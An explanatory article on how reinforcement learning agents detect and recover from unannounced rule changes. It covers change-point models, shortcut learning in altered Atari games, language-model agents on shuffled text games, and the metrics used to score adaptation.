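# How reinforcement learning agents detect sudden rule changes and recover from them

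## What a rule change is and what an agent can do about it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Most of its methods assume that the environment keeps working as it did during training. Research on non-stationary reinforcement learning, some of it under the name "novelty adaptation", examines what happens when the rules change and the agent isn't told.

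*NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates a rule change with a small grid world. An agent must fetch a key, open a locked door and walk to a goal square behind it. At first the yellow key opens the door, but later the blue key opens it instead. The grid looks the same as before, so the agent can learn of the change only by trying a key in the lock.

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states S (here, where the agent stands, which key it carries and whether the door is open), a set of actions A, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R(s, a). A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing an action from what it observes. The return is the total reward from some moment on, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

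Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

The value of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows its policy. Training is a search for the policy with the highest expected return.

Written this way, the key swap changes only two numbers in the MDP. The probability that the yellow key opens the door falls from 1 to 0, and the probability that the blue key opens it rises from 0 to 1.

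*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) lists the assumptions behind the model: the agent observes the full state, the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the transition and reward functions never change. The key swap violates the last assumption. In a sense it also violates the first, because no observation now shows which key works. A hidden fact of this kind is usually called the latent context.

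A model-free agent learns its policy or values directly from reward, without separately learning how doors work. A model-based agent also learns a world model, which predicts the next state or observation from the current one and the action, and uses it to plan or to practise on simulated experience. After a swap, the world model still predicts that the yellow key will open the door, so a single failed attempt contradicts it, whereas a model-free agent mostly registers that reward has become scarcer.

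### Change points and the stretches between them

A rule change is a sudden, lasting and unannounced change in an environment's dynamics, rewards, observations or the meaning of actions. Many papers call it a "novelty". Balloch's definition is stricter than much of the field's because it also requires that the agent could not have anticipated the change and had never met it before. That excludes a rule that returns after an absence, which still counts as a rule change here. *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (Peng, Balloch and Riedl, 2021) gives the example of house rules in *Monopoly*, which are small changes made by one group of players. People who know the original game seldom have much trouble with such changes, but a reinforcement learning agent can fail badly.

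The usual formal model of a rule change is the piecewise-stationary environment. *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Alami, Mahfoud and Moulines, 2023) defines it as a sequence of ordinary MDPs, each lasting from one change point to the next. The states and actions stay the same throughout, but the transition probabilities and rewards may jump by any amount, at times the agent does not know. *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) begins with the simplest version, which has a single change point, one MDP before it and another after. The key swap fits this version exactly.

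Alami and colleagues also assume that the change points do not depend on the agent's behaviour. This is not always true. For example, a robot that wears a groove into the floor causes a rule change itself. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review of the field, treats such cases as "active" non-stationarity and lets the next hidden context z′ depend on the current context, the state and the action, p(z′ | s, a, z). Guarantees that rely on change points being independent of behaviour do not carry over to that setting.

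Papers also differ slightly on what counts as a change. *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (2026) concerns a learner that chooses repeatedly among options, each with its own state that evolves over time. It defines a change point as a moment when some option's long-run average reward changes. If an option's inner workings shift but every average stays the same, that is not a change under this definition, though Alami and colleagues would count it as one.

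The agent may not be able to detect a rule change at the change point. If the keys swap while the agent is walking towards the yellow one, everything it observes agrees with the old rules until it reaches the door.

### What changes, how it unfolds and how much of it shows

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) sorts changes by their source, how they unfold over time and how visible they are. The survey covers agents that adapt without updating their weights, but its categories are useful for other agents too, because each kind of change invalidates a different part of what an agent has learned.

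The key swap is a change of transitions, which makes old evidence about which action leads where unreliable. A change of rewards leaves the transitions as they were but turns former successes into bad examples. The old route to a goal square still leads there, but the square no longer gives a reward. When observations change, perhaps because someone has rewired a sensor, the world works as before but the same reading now stands for something else. When the meaning of actions changes, the same command has a different effect. In one NovGrid variant, the agent must issue the pick-up command twice before anything happens. Mathematically, this is also a change to the transition function, but it is a separate category because the remedy is different. The agent's map of the maze is still correct, and the agent only needs to relearn its controls.

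A rule change can be sudden, gradual or recurring, and Run and Ding point out that no fixed policy of remembering or forgetting suits all three. After a sudden change, the agent should quickly stop trusting old evidence. During gradual drift, it should track the change steadily and give more weight to recent data. If old rules return, an agent that discarded its earlier experience has to learn them again from scratch, so in this case it is better to store that experience separately.

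Rule changes differ in visibility. Some are announced explicitly, some show up in rewards and transitions after a few interactions, and some produce observations that fit several explanations. Run and Ding propose a three-label shorthand that would describe the key swap as "dynamics/abrupt/partial". An agent that copes with announced changes has shown that it can follow an instruction, but not that it can detect a change on its own.

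### Lasting changes and one-off anomalies

After a rule change, the world produces different events, so the agent should discard its old expectations. An outlier, by contrast, is a stray event in a world that still works as before, and the agent should usually ignore it.

In *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning*, Nassar, Bruckner and Frank (2019) put people in both situations. Participants placed a shield on a circle to block balls from an unseen cannon at its centre. In the "changepoint" condition, the cannon's aim stayed fixed for an unpredictable time and then jumped to a random new direction. In the "oddball" condition, the aim drifted slowly, and occasionally a ball landed at a random spot unrelated to later shots. After a large miss, participants therefore needed to move the shield a lot in the changepoint condition but hardly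 at all in the oddball condition.

Participants did roughly this, though they varied a good deal. Across both conditions, surprise had no consistent effect on how far they adjusted (regression coefficient 0.03, p = 0.43), but its effect depended strongly on the condition (0.71 for the interaction). The P300, an electrical brain response, rose after both kinds of surprising shot. A larger P300 went with more learning in the changepoint condition and less in the oddball condition. Surprise is therefore a poor guide to action unless the agent has some idea of what kind of surprises its environment produces.

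An artificial agent is in the same position, since one observation is rarely enough to show whether a rule has changed. Suppose the lock in the grid world jams once in a hundred tries. A single failure with the yellow key is then weak evidence that the lock has changed. If jams are independent, three in a row would happen by chance only one time in a million, so a changed lock becomes a much better explanation.

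### Delta, barrier and shortcut

Lasting changes also differ in how they affect a task's solutions. Balloch and colleagues distinguish three effects by comparing the best solutions before and after the change.

A *delta* change swaps one solution for another. In the standard example, with the yellow and blue keys, the agent still needs one key for one door, but a different key. The paper describes the best solutions before and after the change as "the same", which must mean the same in length or difficulty, since the old plan no longer opens the door.

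A *barrier* change blocks a solution that used to work and leaves only longer ones. For example, a door that opened with one key may now need two. Lava that was harmless may now end the episode when the agent steps on it, so an agent that used to cut across has to walk around it.

A *shortcut* change makes a better solution available. For example, lava that used to end the episode becomes safe to cross, or a door that needed a key is now unlocked.

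The two lava cases make opposite changes to the same part of the transition function, but they pose very different problems. When lava becomes harmful, an agent that crosses it fails immediately and its return falls. If lava becomes safe instead, the old detour still works just as well and the return doesn't change, so the agent will find the shorter path only if it occasionally tries the lava it has learned to avoid.

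Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* showed this asymmetry in mazes decades before the NovGrid vocabulary existed. Sutton compared three agents, Dyna-Q, Dyna-Q+ and the older Dyna-AHC, which each learned a world model and planned with it. Dyna-Q+ also received an exploration bonus proportional to √n for any action it had not tried for n steps, so long-untried actions gradually became more attractive. When Sutton blocked the short path after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one, both Dyna-Q agents found the new path after about 800 further steps, while Dyna-AHC earned almost nothing more. When Sutton opened a shortcut after 3,000 steps and left the long path intact, only Dyna-Q+ discovered it. Before the shortcut appeared, however, Dyna-Q+ collected reward at a slightly lower rate because it kept checking things that had not changed.

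The labels describe the available solutions and do not indicate how the old policy will perform. In NovGrid, changing the forward command to move the agent two squares instead of one is a shortcut, because the goal is now fewer steps away. A policy learned with single steps may still steer badly with double ones.

Some changes have none of these effects. Balloch uses the term "nuisance novelties" for changes that don't alter the best solution, such as a new lock on a door the agent never needs. They can disrupt an adaptation method that reacts to any departure from the old rules, whether or not it matters.

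### Responses, with and without an alarm

Once the rules have changed, an agent or its operators have four broad options:

- Halt, and leave the decision to a person or a safe default.
- Retrain, by updating the policy on experience from the changed environment.
- Infer the new situation from recent experience and act on it, with the network's weights left as they are.
- Rely on earlier training that already covered the change, because the designers trained the agent in many variants of the environment (domain randomization).

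Halting is crude but worth considering, because *Epistemic Exploration for Generalizable Planning and Learning in Non-Stationary Settings* (2024) warns that an agent unable to detect a change may act dangerously as well as poorly. Balloch observes that retraining offline requires data from the changed world, and a deployed system will probably perform badly while gathering it. Broad training beforehand is simple to set up, but some changes will fall outside the range the designers chose. It also differs from inferring a change as it happens. Run and Ding note that an agent may cope with any fixed variant it starts in but still fail when the task changes halfway through an episode, while its memory still holds evidence from the old rules.

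Researchers divide the response to a rule change into detection (noticing that something has changed), characterization (working out what changed) and adaptation (getting the return back up). An agent can easily succeed at one of these without another. A falling return can show that something has changed without showing that the change involves the key. An agent whose world model is already correct about the blue key may still need a lot of practice before its policy reliably fetches it. Balloch stresses that adaptation does not strictly require detection or characterization.

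Several systems depend on explicitly detecting rule changes. Peng and colleagues' *Monopoly* agent plays with a frozen policy and resumes learning only when it detects that the rules differ from those it has recorded. *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection* (2021) also uses detection to help choose between training a new policy and reusing an old one, which is useful when rules recur.

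Sutton's Dyna agents had no separate mechanism for detecting changes. They updated their model and values after every step, whether or not anything had changed, and found the new path through ordinary learning. An agent that infers the latent context from its recent history can also shift its behaviour without signalling a change, and a policy with broad enough training may keep working as it is. Without explicit detection there are no false alarms, but operators also get no signal for when to stop or inspect the agent.

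*Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) describes hidden changes in dynamics that passive observation cannot detect even in principle, because the agent's normal behaviour produces no evidence of them. For example, an agent that always walks round the lava cannot learn from its own detours whether the lava still burns, however many it records.

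## Why agents that have mastered a task fail after a small change

An agent can also fail after a clearly visible change. The best-studied case is *Pong*, the Atari game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth until one side has 21 points. The final score is points won minus points lost, so it ranges from −21 to 21. Many deep reinforcement learning agents, which use a neural network to choose actions based on the pixels on the screen, score close to 21.

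Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that an agent can play *Pong* well while largely ignoring the ball. They built agents called SCoBots, whose decisions a person can read. A SCoBot lists the objects on the screen, calculates relations such as the distance between two of them, and picks an action with a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no tests. The tree for *Pong* depended on the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the opponent's. This works because the opponent's paddle follows the ball with only a small delay, and their heights correlate at above 99%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle more reliable to watch.

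The researchers then hid the opponent's paddle but let the opponent keep playing. SCoBots and ordinary pixel-based agents both dropped to about the level of random play, although the ball was as visible as before.

In another version of *Pong*, called "lazy enemy", the opponent returns the ball and then stands still until the agent has hit it back. This should be no harder for a player who watches the ball. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) tested this version on agents trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm that improves the policy in small steps. Agents trained on ordinary *Pong* averaged 16.0 in that game but −12.6 against the lazy opponent. Agents trained against the lazy opponent from the start reached 18.1, which shows that the same network and algorithm can learn to play this version well. The first group did badly because of what it had learned in ordinary *Pong*.

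### How ordinary training produces these failures

Researchers call the *Pong* failure shortcut learning because the agent relies on a cue that accompanies success in training but doesn't cause it. As long as the opponent tracks the ball, the height of the opponent's paddle is nearly as useful as the ball's height for deciding where to move. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff et al., 2025) draws on earlier work suggesting that networks come to rely on whichever useful feature is simplest to extract, even when another is more informative.

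A shortcut can survive a very long training run because dropping it doesn't increase the reward. Blüml and Derstroff's team trained PPO agents on six kinds of input, from raw pixels to a plain list of objects, and all six scored a perfect 21 on ordinary *Pong*. Against the lazy opponent, their scores ranged from 20 to −21. A policy that tracks the ball and one that tracks the opponent can have exactly the same expected return during training. Training compares policies only by their return, so more training on the same game wouldn't favor either one.

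The agent's training data also narrows as its policy improves, because more of it comes from the situations a good policy visits. In the grid world with the yellow and blue keys, an agent that has mastered the task rarely picks up the blue key. Its network's outputs for states in which it holds that key are therefore based on a few clumsy attempts from early training. After the swap, the agent has to act well in those states to complete the task.

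The closest to direct evidence for this comes from *Kangaroo*, a game in which a mother kangaroo must climb to the top floor to free her joey. Agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the monkeys and the falling coconuts, their PPO agents' scores fell from 1,838 points to 0, while those of a handful of human players rose from 2,344 to 12,200. According to the researchers, the agents had never learned to go to the top because they had never been rewarded for reaching it.

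*Kangaroo* is harder to interpret than *Pong*. Punching monkeys earns more points than the rescue, so the agents were maximizing the score they were given and had no strong reason to climb. PPO agents trained on the monkey-free version from the start also scored 0. Removing the monkeys makes the game easier for a person who understands its goal, but an agent that learns only from points loses the easiest points and faces a long climb before its first reward.

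Inspecting the agent may not reveal a shortcut either. For the *Pong* agents, importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that influenced a decision, marked the ball and both paddles. An observer would have concluded that the agents were attending to the right things. A readable decision tree, followed by a change to the game, revealed the shortcut.

After finding the cause, the SCoBot researchers deleted the opponent from the list of objects the agent could use. The retrained agents played both ordinary *Pong* and the version with the hidden opponent. In *Kangaroo*, the researchers added a reward based on the distance to the joey, and the agents completed the level. Someone has to know which cue or reward is at fault before making either repair.

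### Earlier tests on altered games

Earlier tests had also found that trained game-playing agents did badly when the game changed. In 2017 Kansky and colleagues made changes to *Breakout*, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, such as moving the paddle up or adding a wall. A standard deep agent did much worse on the altered games. Their own system, Schema Networks, learned explicit cause-and-effect rules about objects and performed far better. A year later Farebrother, Machado and Bowling found that DQN, the algorithm that first learned many Atari games from pixels, transferred poorly to alternative modes that the games' designers had built in.

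Agents trained on CoinRun, a platform game, fail differently. The coin was always at the end of the level during training, and agents learned to run to the end instead of to the coin. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2022, agents ran and jumped competently past it. In this kind of failure, called goal misgeneralization, the agent keeps its skills but uses them for a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training. The *Pong* agent, by contrast, loses the skill itself and can no longer hit the ball. CoinRun's levels are generated by a program and differ widely, so variety does not remove a shortcut unless the misleading cue varies too. This is one reason designers sometimes train agents on deliberately altered rules.

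Many of the earlier tests also made the game harder, so a drop in score could be due to either the added difficulty or a flaw in what the agent had learned.

### The HackAtari experiments

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tried to rule out the second explanation by making the games easier. Their tool, HackAtari, overwrites values in a game's memory, such as the opponent's position, while the game runs. By 2025 it offered more than 224 variations of 33 games, and researchers have since used some of them to test change detectors.

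The study tested six pixel-based algorithms: DQN, three of its variants (C51, MDQN and i-DQN), PPO, and IMPALA, which learns from many copies of a game at once. It also tested agents that work from objects, including SCoBots. The agents trained on 200 million frames of the original game, or nearly 39 days of play at 60 frames a second, except for two object-based agents that trained on only 40 million. The researchers then froze the agents and tested them on 17 games and 32 variations, with 30 episodes for each combination. C51 agents were available for only some of the games.

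In a parallel test, people played 15 of the games, with one variation each. The table gives average raw scores before and after six of the changes, as Blüml and colleagues report them.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong*: opponent stands still after its return | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| *Freeway*: all cars stop | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| *Breakout*: paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
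| *Frostbite*: ice floes line up and stay still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| *Kangaroo*: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man*: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

In *Freeway*, the player guides a chicken across a road. Stopping all the cars makes the crossing trivial, yet DQN, C51 and i-DQN went from around 30 crossings to none. In *Breakout*, changing the colour of the paddle and ball ruined PPO's play, but turning all the bricks red did not lower its score (391 before, 413 after). Similar-looking changes can therefore have very different effects, depending on which pixels the network relied on.

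To compare players with very different scores, the researchers used a relative measure of performance change. They subtracted the score of a random player, R, from the measured score, M, in each version:

change = [(M_new − R_new) − (M_old − R_old)] / |M_old − R_old|

A value of −100% means the player has become no better than random. A random player scores about −20.6 in both versions of *Pong*, so the change is roughly −85% for PPO, −10% for IMPALA and +55% for people.

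On this measure, IMPALA lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games used in the human study, and the other pixel-based algorithms generally did worse. IMPALA's raw score fell by more than half on only nine of those games. The tenth appears to be *Bowling*, where its score rose from 45 to 62 after the change, but the score from random play rose even more.

IMPALA nevertheless stayed above the expert human score on average across the variations. The expert scores are those of professional game testers, taken from earlier work. The average leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the results, so a few very high scores can't account for it. An agent that starts far enough above the human score can lose most of its performance and still be very good.

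It is unclear why IMPALA held up better. The researchers suggest that its method of collecting data and correcting for outdated experience may be the reason, and they also point to the importance of network design. According to the main text, only IMPALA used a larger network, but an IMPALA-style network is listed in an appendix for PPO as well. If the appendix is right, the network alone can't explain the gap between the two.

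### People could learn and the agents could not

People improved on 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse on *Bank Heist*, where the variation adds police cars that constantly chase the player, and clearly worse on *Ms. Pac-Man*. The paper gives the number of participants as 128 in one place and 134 in another. The figure of 128 is better supported, because the appendix reports that 160 people finished the study and 128 remained after exclusions.

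Each participant practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes while the researchers recorded the scores, and then played the variation for 15 minutes. While playing the variation, they could notice the change, try things out and improve. The agents could not, because their weights were frozen and none of them had been built to adapt from recent experience. The human scores are averages over all the episodes in the 15 minutes, so they don't show how well people did on their first attempt.

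People had other advantages. The consent form told them that the study was about unknown changes to Atari games, so they had reason to look for one. They always played the variation last, after at least 25 minutes of practice, which may explain some of their improvement. They also brought a lifetime of knowledge about roads, mazes and the likely goals of characters such as a mother kangaroo.

Percentage changes also make beginners look better than they were. Participants in *Pong* started at −15, and their 55% improvement was three points. PPO's "collapse" took it to −15, the participants' starting score. IMPALA was still beating the lazy opponent while people were losing to it heavily. The human averages are also rough because the minimum was only eight players per game. The 95% interval for *Frostbite* after the change runs from about 1,400 to 15,300.

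*Ms. Pac-Man* is the fairest comparison, since a new maze isn't obviously easier and people did worse in it too. Human performance fell by about 37% on the study's measure, against 98% for PPO. The researchers suggest that fatigue may explain part of the human drop, or that participants had learned routes that didn't fit the new maze. If they had learned such routes, they had partly done what the agents did. MDQN lost about two thirds of its performance in the new maze but still scored 1,412, twice the human average.

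The experiments therefore support a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title. They show that a policy from ordinary training often fails on versions of a game that people find easy, and they explain why this happens in *Pong*. They don't show that reinforcement learning agents can't adapt, because the agents had no chance to learn after the change. A fair test would give people and agents the same playing time after the change and score the first episode separately from the later ones. Agents might still do badly on this test, because 15 minutes of *Pong* is only 54,000 frames and long training can also leave a network less able to learn.

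### What seeing objects does and doesn't fix

One remedy for agents that rely on irrelevant pixels is to give them objects as input instead. SCoBots, which work this way, had the smallest overall drop of any agent in the 2025 HackAtari study, about 20%, and lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. When the cars in *Freeway* were stopped, they improved from 30 crossings to 41. But they also started from lower scores in some games, such as *Breakout*, where they scored 21 and PPO scored 391. In the new *Ms. Pac-Man* maze, they fell from 3,620 to 90, which is below random play.

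A simpler approach is to keep the picture and black out everything that isn't an object. In experiments by Blüml and colleagues, agents that saw this masked picture scored 20 against the lazy *Pong* opponent, while those that saw the ordinary screen scored −4. Agents given only a list of object positions and properties scored −21, the worst possible result, so knowing where the objects are isn't enough. The researchers think the masked picture helps because image-processing networks give more weight to things that are close together, and the ball is next to the paddle when it bounces.

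Masks protect agents well against changes in a game's appearance but poorly against changes in how the game works. In the HackAtari tests, an agent that saw each object only as a plain white box scored 259 in ordinary *Breakout* and 256 with a red paddle and ball. The same type of agent went from 33 to 0 in *Freeway* when the cars stopped. Its input still showed quite accurately where every car was, but it had trained only with moving cars.

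Masking can also remove information that turns out to matter, and scores on the original game may not reveal the loss. In *River Raid*, the player flies along a river. Agents whose masks hid the river scored about 8,000 points on the original game, as high as any agent. In a variation called Linear River, they scored under 3,000, while the agent that saw the full picture still scored 6,689.

In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote Atari games from scratch so that researchers can edit the rules directly instead of patching memory. PPO agents trained on 15 of these games performed worse under most modifications, including ones that simplified the game. They also warn that some modifications, such as removing the monkeys from *Kangaroo*, change the objective, the difficulty or the best policy, so a lower score isn't always evidence that the agent learned a shortcut.

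### Language-model agents when only the surface changes

Agents built on large language models start with far more general knowledge than a network trained only on *Pong*, and they can learn from a written record of earlier attempts without changing their weights. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they learn this way, using 20 new text games whose rules are hidden and often odd. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion but hard work doesn't.

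For part of the study, the researchers ran games in two forms. In the control, the characters, objects and layout were the same in every episode. In the "re-shuffled" form, these details changed each episode, but the underlying rule stayed the same. The researchers measured the learning slope, the average gain in normalized score per episode over ten episodes. Because the rule never changes, the comparison tests whether an agent has learned the rule itself or only what worked in one instance of the game, not how it handles a rule change.

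Seven of the nine agents learned more slowly when the details changed. Claude Sonnet 5 improved fastest in the control, at 4.90 points per episode, but slowed to 2.23 when the details changed. Much of its rapid progress in the control therefore probably came from knowledge of that particular instance. Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 4.49 to 2.34, while Claude Opus 5 fell much less, from 4.10 to 3.51. The exceptions were Qwen 3.8 Max, which rose from 3.16 to 3.57, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which rose from 2.51 to 2.71.

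Codex ran on GPT-5.6-SOL. The same model fell from 3.72 to 1.78 when it ran in OpenCode, a different harness (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its record of past events). A drop in this test therefore depends on the whole system, not only on the model. Claude Opus 5.5, the benchmark's best scorer among models running in OpenCode, was not part of this comparison.

In the logs of an office game, Opus 5 worked out a rule from earlier bosses and applied it to new ones, while Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash tested each new boss's preferences from scratch. Some weaker systems kept choosing the same menu position after the options had changed. That position had worked before only because of the option listed there, much as the opponent's paddle in *Pong* had been a useful cue only because it followed the ball.

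## Scoring an agent's response to a change

Frozen agents, like those in the HackAtari study, cannot show recovery. To measure it, researchers have to let the agent keep learning under the new rules and track its return long enough to see whether it recovers.

### Setting up the test

Training should continue until the agent meets a criterion set in advance. Otherwise, a poor result after the change may only mean that the agent was half trained. *NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses a grid world in which an agent gathers materials and crafts a pogo stick. The paper counts an agent as converged when, over five rounds of 4,800 steps, the agent succeeds at least 90% of the time, earns an average reward of at least 400, and does at least as well as in the previous five rounds.

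The rules then change at a time the agent cannot know in advance. To change the rules, NovGrid switches to a different function for building the grid once training reaches a chosen episode. Varying the time of the change between runs is safer, because a developer who always sees it at the same step may tune a method to that step.

Researchers record the agent's return before and after the change. How often they record it matters, because a curve with one point every 20,000 steps can't show a recovery that took 5,000 steps. They also repeat the experiment with different random seeds. In one NovelGym test, the agent had to learn to stand one square away from a trader before trading. A PPO agent needed 350,880 steps on average to adapt, with a standard deviation of 237,039 across ten seeds, so a single run would have been a poor estimate of the average.

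Finally, some runs should contain no change. Any alarm in these control runs is false, and the runs also show whether the return would have drifted anyway. Goel, Tatiya and colleagues tested a planning agent on *NovelGridworlds*, an earlier crafting benchmark, for ten episodes, with new rules from the sixth onward. The agent reported the change every time, a detection rate of 100%. But the benchmark doesn't score false alarms, so an agent that reported a change in every episode would also get 100%.

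### The basic measures

Suppose the rules change at step c. The change first becomes observable at step o, when the agent receives evidence that the old rules would not have produced, and the alarm comes at step a. Write J(t) for the average return around step t, J₀ for the return just after the change, before the agent has learned from it, and J_ref for a reference level. If the researchers follow the agent for H steps after the change, the main measures are:

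- Detection delay = a − o
- False-alarm rate = alarms in unchanged runs / steps in unchanged runs
- Performance drop = J_ref − J₀
- Recovery time = the smallest t for which J(c + t) reaches the target level and stays there for a stated number of episodes
- Final level = the average of J(t) over the last part of the run
- Area lost = the sum of J_ref − J(t) over the H steps after the change

The delay starts at o, so it excludes the time before any evidence reaches the agent. If the change never becomes observable, the delay is undefined and the run counts as a missed detection. An alarm before c is a false alarm, even if a real change follows soon after.

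Detection delay means little without the false-alarm rate, because an alarm that goes off at every step has no delay. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* notes that methods for finding change points have to control both. The unit also matters, because a rate that seems low per step, such as one false alarm per 100,000 steps, adds up to 50 during a training run of 5,000,000 steps.

Papers differ most in how they measure recovery time. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the time from the change until the return reaches the target after hitting its lowest point. It records zero if no recovery was necessary and the full length of the post-change period if the agent never recovered. *Tracking Drift* (2026) expresses recovery time as a percentage of all training steps. Adjusting how much agents explore cut the average from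 about 14.0% to 7.7% for SAC, a common algorithm for continuous control. These percentages are useful for comparing methods within one experiment but not across experiments, because doubling the length of a run halves the percentage even if recovery takes the same number of steps.

Run and Ding recommend adding up the return after the change instead of the shortfall. This ranks agents in the same order as the area lost if they all have the same reference level and observation period.

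### A worked example

The agent that must fetch a key to open a door has a return of 0.95 until the keys swap at step 5,000,000. It reaches the lock and sees the first contrary evidence 40 steps later, and the alarm comes 25 steps after that. The detection delay is therefore 25 steps. Counting from the change would give 65, but the detector had no evidence during the first 40 steps because the agent was still walking to the lock.

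The return falls to 0.10 and climbs back to 0.80 after 400,000 steps. For simplicity, suppose it rises in a straight line and then stays at 0.80. Suppose also that the researchers watch for 1,000,000 steps and define recovery as reaching 95% of a reference level. If the working key is now further away and longer routes earn less, the best possible return may be only 0.80, which would put the obvious reference, the old return of 0.95, out of reach.

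| Measure | Reference 0.95 (old return) | Reference 0.80 (best now possible) |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Recovery target | 0.9025 | 0.76 |
| Recovery time | Never reached | About 377,000 steps |
| Final level, as a share of the reference | 84% | 100% |
| Average shortfall per step | 0.29 | 0.14 |

The agent recovered completely relative to the best return possible under the new rules, but it never regained its return from before the change, so its area lost against that earlier level keeps growing. The new rules made 0.15 of the initial 0.85 drop unavoidable. When the best possible return is the reference, the area lost is an empirical measure of dynamic regret, which is the return lost relative to a player who always uses the best policy for the current rules.

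The old return is still worth reporting because it shows how much the change hurt the people who rely on the agent, but it can't show how well the agent adapted.

In a small grid, researchers can calculate the best possible return. In larger environments, they can estimate it by training agents from scratch under the new rules and taking the highest return these agents reach, though a better policy may exist.

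Agents trained from scratch on the changed task also show whether the earlier training helped. In Balloch's lava maze, plain PPO needed about 1.7 million steps to learn the task from scratch when the lava was deadly. PPO agents that had first trained with harmless lava needed about 2.6 million steps after it became deadly, and only 60% of them converged. Starting over looks quicker here than adapting, although both averages leave out runs that failed to converge, and the runs varied widely.

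### How the benchmarks define their scores

NovGrid and Balloch's later dissertation both report "resilience", but a high score is good in NovGrid and bad in the dissertation. NovGrid defines resilience as the trained agent's return under the new rules, before any adaptation, minus a random agent's return. The dissertation defines it as the agent's best return before the change minus its return afterwards without adaptation. If a random agent earns 0, the agent in the worked example has a resilience of 0.10 by the first definition and 0.85 by the second.

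The other NovGrid measures are the return after one episode under the new rules, the number of steps to converge again and the level at which the agent converges. The original paper tested a PPO agent on the key swap after 500,000 training steps. The agent's resilience was 0.053, its return after one episode was 0.22, and it converged again after about 300,000 steps at 0.8, below its earlier level.

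For the dissertation's experiments, Balloch made "adaptive efficiency" more precise, as the number of steps until the agent reaches 95% of maximum performance on the new task. A second measure, the transfer area under the curve, combines the periods before and after the change:

Tr-AUC = ½ × (final return on the old task + average return on the new task)

The average covers the period until the agent reaches its final level on the new task. In the worked example, the return averages 0.45 over that period, so Tr-AUC is ½ × (0.95 + 0.45) = 0.70. Balloch included the old task so that an agent couldn't score well by learning little before the change. The drawback is that half the score measures performance before the change. An agent that earns 0.95 before the change and averages 0.55 afterwards gets the same 0.75 as one that earns 0.75 throughout.

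NovelGridworlds assigns a cost to each action and scores agents on total cost instead of returns. The main measure divides the total after the change by the total before, so a value above 1 means that the task's cost has risen. When a fence appeared in one bow-making task, the planning agent's ratio rose to 1.80. Part of that increase was unavoidable because the agent had to break through the fence. The benchmark also records the number of steps to finish the task and whether the agent reported the change.

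NovelGym has five measures: the success rate before the change, the immediate fall in that rate, the time to converge again, the success rate after convergence, and the difference in how long the agent takes to finish the task. The last of these can reverse a verdict. In one test, trees became unbreakable without an axe. A hybrid agent, which plans with explicit rules and uses PPO to learn its way around failures, adapted in 68,160 steps, while an agent that simply continued training with PPO took 114,240. But the hybrid agent then needed about 117 more steps per task than before the change, and the PPO agent only about 63 more. (The published formula subtracts the later time from the earlier one, but the reported values make sense only with the sign reversed.)

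Goel and colleagues write in the NovelGym paper that the hybrid agents adapted faster than the others after every change. In their results, however, plain PPO adapted faster when the crafting table caught fire, taking 127,200 steps compared with 252,000 for the hybrid version.

### Ways to get the wrong answer

Averaging recovery time only over the runs that recovered is the most serious error. Balloch compared plain PPO with ten exploration methods, which push an agent to try unfamiliar things. When harmless lava became deadly, RE3 had the best adaptive efficiency, at 0.90 million steps, just ahead of NoisyNets at 0.96 million. But only 20% of the RE3 runs recovered, against 80% for NoisyNets. If each failed run counted as, say, 10 million steps, the averages would be about 8.2 million for RE3 and 2.8 million for NoisyNets. NoisyNets also scored well above RE3 on Tr-AUC, which includes runs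 that failed after the change, with 0.84 against 0.68. Reports should always give the share of runs that recovered alongside the recovery time.

Averages can hide a split between runs in other ways. After Goel and colleagues shuffled the effects of the agent's actions in NovelGridworlds, the agent's success rate averaged 80%, with a standard deviation of 40 points. Eight perfect trials and two complete failures would produce those numbers. The researchers suspect that some shuffles swapped the effects of only two actions and so were much milder than others.

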